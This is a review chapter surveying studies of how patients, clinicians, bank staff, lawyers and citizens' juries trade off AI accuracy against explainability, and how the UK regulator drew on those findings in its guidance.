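The slider studies went to the opposite extreme by giving the explainable option no accuracy at all. Without contradicting herself, a patient could prefer an explained system that is as accurate as her doctor to an unexplained one that is more accurate, and still put the slider on the accurate side because she does not want a system that is always wrong. The two studies therefore don't show that Danes and Americans have different values, or even that either group changed its mind between questions.

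### Patients and dermatologists

The range of accuracy levels on offer doesn't explain every preference for explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) discusses a German-language conjoint survey on skin cancer diagnosis that Hekler helped carry out. Its 178 patients could choose an AI that was worse than the average dermatologist, equally good or better. They still gave more weight to explainability than to diagnostic accuracy (26.6% versus 20.6%). The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% versus 16.0%).

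The same survey included 115 dermatologists, who reversed the order, giving accuracy 33% of the weight and explainability 20%. Both groups chose between the same levels of accuracy and explanation, so this difference is harder to attribute to the options than the one between Denmark and the US. Wanner and colleagues, whom Ploug and colleagues cite, found a similar order among industry experts choosing AI systems for aircraft turbine maintenance, who gave performance 61% and explainability 20%.

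Patients and dermatologists differ less in what they would refuse outright. If neither the doctor nor the patient could follow how the AI had reached its assessment, 42% of the patients and 48% of the dermatologists found this unacceptable. Similar shares, 37% of the patients and 36% of the dermatologists, consistently rejected systems that did not explain individual cases. Dermatologists may thus care more about accuracy once a system meets some minimum of explainability, but be just as unwilling as patients to accept a system that falls below that minimum.

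The survey's wording may have led patients to give explainability more weight. The best option was an AI that showed the criteria it had used, such as colour, and the relevant parts of the image. The worst was an AI that explained no individual cases and had failed to show, in a clinical trial, that it paid attention to biologically relevant structures. Patients could reasonably have taken that failure as a sign that the AI was unreliable, so part of the weight they gave to explainability may have reflected concern about accuracy. Hekler and Buettner contrast the patients' answers with those of the UK citizens' juries, which strongly favoured accuracy in health care, and conclude that such preferences depend heavily on context.

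### Choosing with the accuracy figures in view

Giving accuracy in numbers avoids both the extreme ends of the slider and the vagueness of "significantly better". In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) offered three systems to 468 people, most of them in the UK. System A was right 75% of the time and fully transparent, B was right 85% of the time and partly transparent, and C was right 95% of the time and not transparent. Participants took the role of someone selecting a system for an organisation.

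Each participant saw one of four settings. In medicine, the AI used images of the eye to estimate the risk of a retinal disease. In credit, it predicted whether applicants would repay a loan, and in hiring it screened applicants. In criminal justice, it selected offenders for places in a rehabilitation programme. Hunsicker and colleagues analysed the choices with a regression model that can estimate how many people would choose each system.

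| Setting | A: 75% accurate, fully transparent | B: 85% accurate, partly transparent | C: 95% accurate, not transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Criminal justice | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Credit | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Hiring | 37% | 34% | 29% |

The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in credit or hiring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people fear the consequences of medical errors more and expect to understand medical explanations less well. Applicants for jobs and loans, by contrast, are used to getting reasons from the people who decide.

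The setting explained little of the disagreement, since the whole model accounted for only about 4% of the variation in choices. Even in medicine, almost a quarter of people would accept 20 extra errors per hundred cases to get full transparency. People who generally trust automated systems were more likely to choose accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring technology tended more towards transparency. Hunsicker and colleagues measured both traits after the choice, so the choice may have influenced how people answered the questions about those traits.

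Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether wording could change the result. Half of the participants saw accuracy rates, such as 95%, and the other half saw the equivalent error rates, such as 5%. The researchers had expected error rates to push people towards the most accurate system, but found no significant effect. However, participants who saw accuracy rates considered the system they had chosen more competent and trusted it more. A vendor could therefore score better on a trust survey just by reporting accuracy rates instead of error rates.

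The three systems were ten points apart in accuracy, a much larger gap than between most readable models and black boxes for credit. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with smaller differences. It began with 154 people, ten of whom were dropped for failing validation questions. The rest saw predictions about income, credit and reoffending. For each prediction, they could rely on a short, readable rule or a black box, and they saw the estimated accuracy of both.

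About 80% chose the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box. This is a relative loss, so if the black box was right 80% of the time, the rule was right at least 76.8% of the time. At a loss of 5%, about another 20% of participants abandoned the rule. At least 30% still preferred it when the loss reached 25%. Hunsicker and colleagues' results are roughly similar. In credit, hiring and criminal justice, 35% to 37% of people would accept a drop from 95% to 75% accuracy, which is a relative loss of 21%.

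These figures come closest to an estimate of how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation in credit and justice, but the sample limits what one can conclude from them. Participants were 28 years old on average, and most studied computer science or business. Pan and colleagues describe them as current and future users of machine learning, which makes them more like developers and professionals than defendants or people denied credit.

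Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran a much larger conjoint experiment on the same two domains but did not include explanation as a factor. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, they asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, who release defendants before trial or approve bank loans. The decision-makers also differed in how many of the people they released or approved went on to commit a crime or default, and in their false positive rates for white people and for minorities.

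When humans and algorithms performed equally well, respondents preferred humans on average, but they wanted much the same performance from both. They also ranked the performance measures similarly for bail and for loans. Fairness between the groups affected their choices but was not a high priority. Since people seem to weigh errors similarly in the two domains, any difference in how much opacity they accept from bail and credit algorithms would have to come from something else, such as how much they value being given a reason or a chance to object, neither of which the experiment could measure.

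### Whether affected people choose differently

Most participants in these experiments were not awaiting a real decision, though for health care this may not distort the results much. In Ploug and colleagues' Danish sample, 36.5% had a chronic illness and 14.2% had been hospital inpatients in the past year. Neither was significantly associated with the weight people gave to explanation or performance. Nussberger and colleagues also ran an exploratory test in which people imagined being either an affected patient or the person responsible for the decision, and stated attitudes to explainability did not differ between the two roles. But imagining a role in a survey is much easier than living with the result, and the patients and dermatologists in the skin cancer survey did differ.

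Outside health care, the public may be a poor substitute for the people affected. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports an experiment with 739 people in the UK, 47% of whom claimed welfare benefits. The experiment measured how much accuracy they would give up for faster AI decisions on benefit claims. On average, participants would accept a loss of five percentage points in accuracy to save a week. Claimants were consistently more reluctant than other participants to let the AI decide.

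Participants also predicted how the other group would answer. Claimants predicted the non-claimants' answers almost exactly, while non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points. The experiment tested a trade-off between accuracy and speed and did not involve explanations, but people could easily make the same mistake about their value. People who have never been refused a loan or bail may misjudge how much an explanation is worth to someone who has.

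## Citizens' juries and workshops

A citizens' jury gives a small group several days to consider a question, whereas people who answer a survey or take part in an online experiment usually spend a few minutes on one they have never considered before. The organisers choose jurors who resemble the wider population, experts give evidence and take questions, and the jurors discuss the issue before they vote. In 2019, two British juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Both strongly preferred the more accurate system without explanations in health care, but most jurors rejected it for hiring and criminal justice.

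### How the British juries worked

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester jointly commissioned the juries. One met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February and the other in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March, according to the Jefferson Center, the US organisation that developed the citizens' jury method in the 1970s and provided the facilitators.

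*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the juries. The organisers chose 18 jurors for each city from 451 applicants, and 32 of the 36 came through a job website. As a group, the jurors roughly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and their comfort with automation roughly matched the results of a national survey. The organisers excluded anyone with specialist knowledge and paid each juror £500.

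Each jury first heard from four expert witnesses. One explained the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and another explained the law. According to the regulator's report, ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first and Alan Winfield for putting explanations first. Three independent reviewers checked all the materials for bias towards either side.

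On the third and fourth days, the jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job applicants, matching donated kidneys with patients, and choosing which offenders could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. For each use, they chose from the same three systems. System A followed rules written by people and was right 75% of the time, less often than a human expert, but anyone could trace its full reasoning. System B combined many decision trees and was right 85% of the time, about as often as an expert. It showed which factors mattered but not how. System C used deep learning and was right 95% of the time, more often than an expert, but gave no explanation.

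For each use, the jurors watched an interview with someone who knew the field, discussed the systems in small groups and then voted anonymously. They also rated how important it was for the person concerned to get an explanation.

| Use of AI | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation | Rated an explanation very or fairly important |
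|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 (0%) | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) | 10 (28%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) | 13 (36%) |
| Recruitment | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) | 24 (67%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) | 26 (72%) |

The last column shows that some jurors wanted an explanation but voted against getting one. Thirteen jurors considered an explanation at least fairly important in kidney matching, but only three voted for a system that provided any. So at least ten jurors whom an opinion poll would have counted as supporters of explainability must have chosen the black box.

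### The jurors' reasons

In the stroke case, jurors put accuracy first because a wrong diagnosis can kill. They also noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, so patients would lose little if an AI system didn't either. In the kidney case, one juror wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Better matching also wastes fewer organs, which helps others on the waiting list. Many jurors also thought the most accurate system was the fairest, because it could diagnose strokes at night, when no specialist is available, and would shortlist kidney patients only by how well the organ suited them.

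Jurors saw less value in accuracy for recruitment. They doubted that any one person is best for a job, and thought that better shortlists would mainly help the recruitment company's reputation. But an applicant who knows why she was rejected can act on the reason before she applies elsewhere. A patient usually can't change whatever made a kidney unsuitable, though a few jurors pointed out that an explanation might help someone avoid a second stroke.

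The criminal justice case produced the most heated discussion. Jurors wanted offenders to know what they had to work on, and they wanted to be able to check for bias, because the data came from people's past judgments. Some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all, so some votes against system C may reflect disbelief in its stated 95% accuracy more than a strong wish for an explanation. Others defended the black box because they thought it would remove the prejudices of individual officers.

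Support for the black box in health care also came with reservations. One Coventry juror predicted that doctors would follow a machine that is almost always right even when it was wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Others asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. One worried that the kidney data would favour people who were already in better health.

The ICO reports that when the jurors answered general questions on the last day, none wanted explanations in every context, and only one thought an AI system should explain a decision that a human would not normally explain. Requiring AI systems to explain only what humans normally explain is an easy rule to apply, but it makes the standard for AI depend on what professionals happen to do now. Patients who rarely hear how a doctor reached a diagnosis would have no claim to hear it from an AI system either.

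The jurors' reasons also don't apply equally well to all of medicine. Someone with a stroke needs treatment at once, and someone waiting for a kidney already knows that she wants one. The woman with the mammogram has time to think and still has to decide whether she wants the extra scan.

### Doubts about the health care result

Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear and consistent, and that real systems may perform differently. The 20-point gap between systems A and C is unusually large, which probably increased support for system C in health care. A juror who chose system C to avoid ten wrong diagnoses per hundred might have decided differently if it avoided only one.

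In criminal justice, 15 jurors chose the explainable system A even though the exaggerated accuracy gap favored the black box. A smaller gap would have given them even less reason to choose the black box. In practice there may be no gap, since three readable rules performed about as well as COMPAS in Florida. The invented figures therefore weaken the health care result more than the criminal justice one.

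The options also left out post hoc explanations. A hospital could run SHAP on a deep learning system and get an approximate version of system B's list of factors while keeping system C's accuracy. The ICO concedes that some experts call the choice it gave jurors a false dichotomy. It adds that the organisers may have overemphasised accuracy and that they left out information about how robust the systems were.

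Another problem is that the questions encouraged jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. Some of the industry representatives who later discussed the results with the ICO wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. An explanation helps a misdiagnosed patient if it lets a doctor notice the mistake. System A makes 25 mistakes per hundred patients and system C makes 5, so doctors would have to catch 20 of system A's 25 mistakes to match system C, assuming they caught none of system C's. With system B, they would have to catch 10 out of 15. That would be difficult, but researchers can measure how often explanations help doctors catch mistakes, and the jurors had no figures for this.

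The witnesses also differed between fields. For health care, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, a charity. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems. No rejected applicant or offender gave evidence, though such testimony might have increased support for explanations in those fields and widened the gap with health care. Testimony did influence some votes. One juror justified choosing an unexplained stroke diagnosis by citing evidence that most stroke patients never ask how doctors reached their diagnosis.

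With only 36 jurors, the percentages are also imprecise. If the jurors were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 94% for support for the black box in stroke diagnosis, and from 27% to 58% for system A in criminal justice. Even these intervals are too narrow, because jurors who spend a week together influence each other. In some ways the study has a sample of two juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. They agreed on health care, but on recruitment Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B. The overall majority for system B therefore depended on Coventry, although both juries had seen the same evidence and worked with the same facilitators.

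The experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues used the same three accuracy levels and suggests how people might answer without a week of evidence. In hiring and criminal justice, its participants chose the black box slightly more often than the jurors did, but in medicine they chose it only about half as often. The part-worths from the Danish conjoint imply that the nearest equivalents of systems B and C would have been almost equally popular, whereas the jurors preferred C by 31 to 5 in the stroke case. Deliberation may have made the jurors value accuracy more, but the stroke case was also more urgent than the retinal disease in Hunsicker's experiment. The votes on the systems that Van der Veer and colleagues report were all taken after the discussions, so it is unclear how many jurors changed their minds.

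McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examines the juries' findings using the concept of ambivalence and questions whether the jurors had such clear preferences. She argues that additional metrics and other forms of explanation could have led to different conclusions. The published votes are compatible with some ambivalence, since at least ten jurors chose an unexplained kidney match even though they considered an explanation important. But ambivalent jurors still had to choose, and 33 of 36 chose the same way. To overturn that result, a new jury would probably have to consider different options, such as a black box with a post hoc explanation.

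### Shorter workshops in four countries

In late 2019, a team from Google and the polling company Ipsos adapted the British materials for five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020, *A cold, technical decision-maker*). The team kept the three accuracy levels and the stroke and recruitment cases, and added credit scoring and police use of facial recognition. Each workshop lasted three hours and had no expert witnesses. The paper doesn't report the votes because the voting procedure changed between workshops, so it shows how people reason about these choices but not how many hold each view.

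On strokes, many participants agreed with the juries. A Finnish participant said that a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". When discussing credit and policing, people thought more about being someone the system gets wrong. One German was satisfied with a system that works in 19 out of 20 cases, while others said that 95% accuracy is no help to someone in the remaining 5%. Another German feared that if every institution used the same system, anyone it misjudged would fail everywhere. Today a rejected borrower can try another bank, which might use different criteria.

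Some participants would accept a decision without an explanation if they could appeal it. One American did not expect to understand an explanation of a credit score, and preferred the most accurate system as long as there was someone to discuss the result with. Others in the same workshop replied that an appeal has to start from an explanation. Whether it does probably depends on the decision. A man whom the police have wrongly matched to a face on camera can prove he was elsewhere without knowing how the system works, but a borrower who doesn't know why the bank refused her can't tell which of her records to dispute.

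High accuracy can make an appeal harder. One American preferred the 75% accurate facial recognition system, reasoning that the police would trust it less and be less likely to use its matches as evidence. This is a reasonable concern for an innocent suspect, though a less accurate system would also produce more false matches.

Woodruff and colleagues also identify a wish for what they call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the normal rules. Participants gave the example of a parent who falls behind on payments because a child's accident has led to huge medical bills. She may understand why her credit score fell and agree that the data are correct, but still want someone to make an exception. Neither an explanation nor an appeal that only checks for errors would give her one.

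One British participant said that a company would want accuracy from a recruitment system while an applicant would want an explanation, and others murmured agreement. The British juries had voted on which system the health service or another organisation should choose. They might have voted for explanation more often, at least in recruitment, if they had been asked which system they would want to be judged by.

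### How organisers limit the debate

Every option before the British juries was an AI system, so jurors could not vote to leave the decision to people. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. Only three jurors voted against the black box for kidney matching, so at least 20 of those 23 voted for it. They may have changed their minds about automation, or they may have chosen what they considered the best of three automated systems.

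Juries asked a more open question gave different answers. The RSA, a British charity, held juries on when automated decisions are appropriate. According to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, participants wanted human oversight in criminal justice and an outside body to audit recruitment systems. They also worried that AI would lack empathy in health care, where the ICO's jurors had strongly favoured the black box. Someone could agree with both juries, because a hospital can use the most accurate system and still have a doctor deliver the news.

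*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes in unusual detail how researchers in Brussels restricted their own jury. They asked residents to set principles for an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during shortages. Because the project's funding and purpose assumed such a system would exist, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all. One juror complained of bias because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The only expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar, although the researchers could in principle have invited people who run local energy-sharing schemes.

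Attendance was another weakness. The researchers selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and 9 to the last. Those who remained were probably more interested in the subject than most residents. In its final list of principles, the jury demanded algorithms that people can audit, in ordinary language, and a way for users to object. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list looked much like the abstract principles that experts write without a jury.

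Even so, juries have an advantage over polls because jurors can give reasons, which can be checked and applied to new cases in a way that a percentage can't. At the start, the British jurors feared that AI would put people out of work and that "the robots might take over", according to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from a Manchester research centre. By the end of the week they could say which decisions needed explaining and why. If jurors want explanations in hiring because applicants can improve, for instance, the same reason applies to a borrower who can pay off a debt. The jurors had no credit case to vote on, but some of Woodruff's participants gave this reason for wanting credit scores explained.

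### What the regulator did with the results

The British government had asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. In March 2019 the two bodies took the juries' findings to three discussions with data scientists, executives, lawyers and others, most of them from private companies. These participants generally considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable, especially in health care. Some thought that a doctor needs an explanation more than a patient does. The executives suggested that organisations sometimes blame technical difficulties for a lack of explanations when the real obstacle is cost.

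The ICO concluded that no single approach to explanation would suit every decision, and made context one of the principles of its planned guidance. It suggested that jurors who thought patients would struggle with the details of a diagnosis might still want them to have other information, such as how the system had been tested for safety. Van der Veer and colleagues went further, arguing that a right to an explanation in all circumstances may not match what citizens want, and that policymakers should consider separate rules for each field. They also contrasted the jurors' views with a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though the physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it.

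The regulator published the guidance in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). It advises organisations to be transparent and accountable, and to consider the context and the effects of a decision on people. But the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice rather than a statutory code, so the juries influenced official advice without creating new legal duties.

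That advice may soon change. The guidance containing it, ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, is now marked as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it easier for organisations to automate important decisions. In spring 2026 the regulator consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the draft tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations", which fits the jurors' concern that people might not understand what they were told.

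The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the code as forthcoming.

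## What professionals want, and studies that ask both groups

Doctors like explanations, at least when they don't have to give anything up to get them. In a 2020 survey by Diprose and colleagues, 88% of physicians preferred explainable AI. Because the survey didn't require a trade-off, its result is comparable to the polls in which patients asked for reasons, but not to the votes of jurors who had to give up accuracy to get them.

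Interviews reveal more about how doctors would use an explanation, and many would rarely look at one. Doctors also worry about lawsuits, which gives them reasons unrelated to the patient to want or avoid explanations.

### When doctors want an explanation

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians who regularly read ECGs. Most didn't particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its result, as long as it was highly accurate. "I actually want to know less," said one emergency doctor, who already felt overwhelmed with information. Others pointed out that experienced doctors read ECGs partly by instinct, which is also hard to explain. A few wanted explanations, to learn a system's weaknesses or to reassure patients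 that doctors understand their machines.

The interviewers were developing an explainable program of their own and showed the clinicians some of its coloured ECGs. The clinicians liked the colours because they showed where to look, but cared less that the program behind them was explainable. Their lack of interest is more convincing because this setting would normally encourage people to speak well of explainability.

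These interviews are consistent with Diprose's survey because the ECG clinicians assumed high accuracy and, like the surveyed physicians, never had to choose between accuracy and an explanation.

But high accuracy is a demanding condition. Most of the clinicians distrusted the automatic readings that ECG machines already produce, which one called "wildly inaccurate", and several recalled early advice to ignore them. A doctor who accepts an unexplained system only if it is accurate needs some way other than an explanation to know that it is accurate. *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez), a small study with six interviews and 41 questionnaires, found that healthcare professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust in AI, but still consistently asked for explanations.

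Sometimes doctors can check a prediction themselves. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a program that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. The researchers showed them two cases in which the program had been right, each with two post hoc explanations produced by different methods. In one case, one method put the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm at the top of its list, and the other left it out of its three main factors.

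The two lists are so different that they can hardly both be good accounts of what the program did, but this didn't trouble the clinicians much. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take almost any alert seriously, even if it was poorly explained, because finding out what is wrong with the patient is the staff's job. Ten clinicians wanted information they could act on, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure.

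An alert like this sends someone to the bedside, where an examination may soon show whether the patient is getting worse, but no examination can show whether the woman with the mammogram really has a five-year risk of 2.4%. Intensive care staff may therefore need explanations less than doctors who can't quickly check a prediction. Rahman and colleagues also showed the staff only correct predictions, and a bad explanation does the least harm when the prediction is right. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and more to junior staff than to senior staff.

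Doctors are more interested in an explanation when they disagree with the AI. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician would probably open the explanation only if the program's estimate of a patient's risk differed from the clinician's own impression. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, cites two other studies in which explanations became more important when the AI might differ from the clinician. It also cites five studies in which physicians' trust increased with explainability.

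Most patients can't use disagreement in this way. The woman with the mammogram has no estimate of her own to compare with the 2.4%, so she can't tell whether this is a case where she should ask questions. She either wants an explanation every time or relies on her doctor to notice when something looks wrong.

Developers and doctors have different ideas of what doctors need to know. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a result and what to do about it, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. A developer could publish everything the AI experts considered important and still leave a doctor unsure what to do about a high score.

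### Doctors' fear of liability

The Dutch clinicians also said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) examined this concern more closely by interviewing ten physicians. They showed each physician an imaginary patient record with an AI that recommended a prescription, and asked what would make them confident in it and what mistakes they expected. They deliberately left the law out of their questions.

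All ten worried that doctors would follow the AI without thinking, which could count as negligence. One imagined a doctor missing a heart attack because the AI had attributed the patient's chest pain to acid reflux and the doctor treated that instead. Another said that responsibility for prescribing is "still 100% on me."

Doctors already protect themselves by following official guidelines, consulting specialists and recording that they did so. Several physicians didn't know how an AI system would fit into these habits. One wondered how a lawyer might use a record of whether she had accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

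Most of the physicians would completely disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. But the HIV clinician wanted to read the explanation when the AI disagreed. The difference may come from what the two programs do. A doctor can respond to a risk estimate by taking a second look at the patient, but has to sign a recommended prescription to follow it.

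A written explanation could increase a doctor's legal risk as well as reduce it. A patient's lawyer could use the record against her if she ignored a good reason for the system's advice or accepted a bad one. An unexplained score leaves the lawyer with less evidence, but the doctor also has less to say in her own defence.

These fears may not match the law. Mansi and Riedl cite research in which physicians misjudged their legal risk and policy changes did little to alter their perception of it. Lawyers and doctors also disagree about who should be liable. The American Medical Association has opposed making clinicians fully liable for an autonomous AI's diagnosis that they would not be comfortable making themselves, while several legal scholars want to divide the risk among doctors, developers and others. Until someone settles this, a doctor may ask for an explanation her patient doesn't need,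 or prefer to avoid one that would help.

### Bank staff and lawyers

Bank employees answer much as doctors do when they don't have to give up anything for an explanation. In the small British survey by Lui and colleagues, the share of bank employees who supported a mandatory right to an explanation was almost the same as the share of physicians in Diprose's study who preferred explainable AI.

Support was 12 points higher among the public in that survey, which suggests that bank staff are slightly less insistent than their customers, but this is weak evidence. Even if the 37 employees had been a random sample, the true figure for bank staff could be anywhere from about 72% to 94%. The two questions were also worded differently. The employees' support fell sharply when they had to weigh this right against the bank's trade secrets.

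People who know a field may also trust AI less in general. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, cite several studies in which knowledge of the subject tended to reduce trust, including one on peer-to-peer lending. But a loan officer who distrusts a score may still have to use it and tell the applicant why the bank denied the loan.

Lawyers have stricter requirements for explanations than doctors or bank staff. According to Mansi and Riedl, lawyers want to look inside a complex system to prevent injuries or establish who was at fault, whereas computer scientists mainly want explanations that help users act. Some legal scholars therefore reject post hoc explanations, which Babic and Cohen call "insincere by design". A rough list of factors may be enough for a loan officer who has to give a customer some explanation, but it could mislead a court trying to find out why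 a system made a harmful mistake.

These are mostly the views of scholars, not of the judges and probation officers who read risk scores. Practising lawyers also represent clients, so a defendant's lawyer would want to see how COMPAS calculated a score, while a lawyer for its vendor would want to protect the trade secret.

### How much opacity each group accepts

A doctor and a patient can both insist on an explanation but disagree about what it should include. They can also like the same explanation but disagree about how many extra errors they would accept to get it. Only the second disagreement is about how much opacity to accept. To measure it, researchers have to offer both groups the same choice between an explanation and something else they value, such as accuracy.

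Few studies ask both groups, and the two clearest examples are both medical. In the German-language conjoint study on skin cancer, 115 dermatologists gave more weight to accuracy, while 178 patients gave more weight to explainability. Han and colleagues asked doctors and computer science students a single question at the end of an experiment: whether they prefer medical models that are more accurate but less interpretable, or more interpretable but less accurate.

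| Preferred model | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, less interpretable | 7 (32%) | 6 (29%) |
| More interpretable, less accurate | 8 (36%) | 3 (14%) |
| It depends | 7 (32%) | 12 (57%) |

Among those who chose a side, the doctors preferred accuracy by six to three, while the students were almost evenly divided. The difference is in the same direction as in the skin cancer survey, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). With groups this small, true support for the interpretable model could be anywhere from about 47 points higher among students to 3 points higher among doctors. Students on university computer science courses are also an odd substitute for patients.

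The most common answer among the doctors was "it depends". They said accuracy matters more in some clinical situations, especially where medical knowledge is limited, and that they want to know how confident a model is. The British jurors also voted differently depending on the decision, though they had four specific cases to consider and Han's participants had none.

Together, the two comparisons cover 136 doctors and 200 other people. Neither included borrowers, defendants, or the professionals who make decisions about them. The best evidence that experts and affected people accept different amounts of opacity comes from one survey about skin cancer. But in that survey, similar shares of both groups refused a system that neither doctor nor patient could understand.

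### What each group looks for in an explanation

Most of Han's experiment was about the explanations themselves. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaves, and aligned if it matches what people already know about the subject. An explanation can be aligned without being faithful, for example if it highlights the diseased part of a lung when the model relied on something else.

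Han and colleagues asked 22 students and 22 doctors to imagine advising a company or regulator on whether to recommend various image-reading models, all 97% accurate. For each image, participants saw which areas had supposedly mattered most to the model, along with a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. Researchers calculate this score by making many slightly altered versions of the image and counting how often a simple model, which serves as the explanation, gives the same output as the image-reading model or a similar one. A score of 0.95 means the explanation describes the image-reading model well for images close to the original, and 0.05 means it hardly describes it at all.

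The researchers invented the explanations and scores so they could pair high and low faithfulness with highlights in the right and wrong places. Participants rated each model on a five-step scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2).

One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students didn't. To find out whether any difference came from knowledge or from being a doctor, the researchers added a task in which the students were the experts. They taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females.

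The table shows how many points participants' trust rose when an explanation was aligned instead of unaligned, and when it was faithful instead of unfaithful. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Participants | Effect of alignment, if faithful | Effect of alignment, if unfaithful | Effect of faithfulness, if aligned | Effect of faithfulness, if unaligned |
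|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.5* | 1.05* | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8* |

The experts in both tasks based their trust mainly on alignment. Students did the same once they knew the butterflies, so the habit comes from knowing the subject rather than from medical training. A further task supports this. When the researchers taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species, alignment raised trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points, and the groups did not differ significantly.

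Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Neither faithfulness nor alignment significantly affected the students' trust in the X-ray models. Among laypeople, faithfulness had a significant effect only on doctors, who counted as laypeople when looking at butterflies. Real patients would also rarely see a faithfulness score, and without one they have no obvious way to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

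The experts' reliance on alignment, which the researchers call a cognitive bias, is sometimes reasonable. When an explanation is faithful, a doctor should care whether it highlights the right part of the X-ray, because a model that relies on another part may have learned something irrelevant, like the network that used the word "portable". The highlights in an unfaithful explanation reveal almost nothing about the model, so their position shouldn't matter. But the doctors' trust rose by 1.11 points when an unfaithful explanation highlighted the right place.

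Similarly, one of Mansi and Riedl's physicians said that if the AI's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug, they would start to doubt everything else on the screen. This is a good way to catch some errors, but it fails when a wrong prediction comes with a plausible explanation. A patient who relies on her doctor to check the AI's reasoning may therefore get less protection than she expects.

Doctors and patients may also differ over counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. For example, if a program predicts that a woman has a high risk of diabetes, the explanation might be that she would have fallen below the threshold if she weighed ten kilos less. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios.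 Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patients' stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals.

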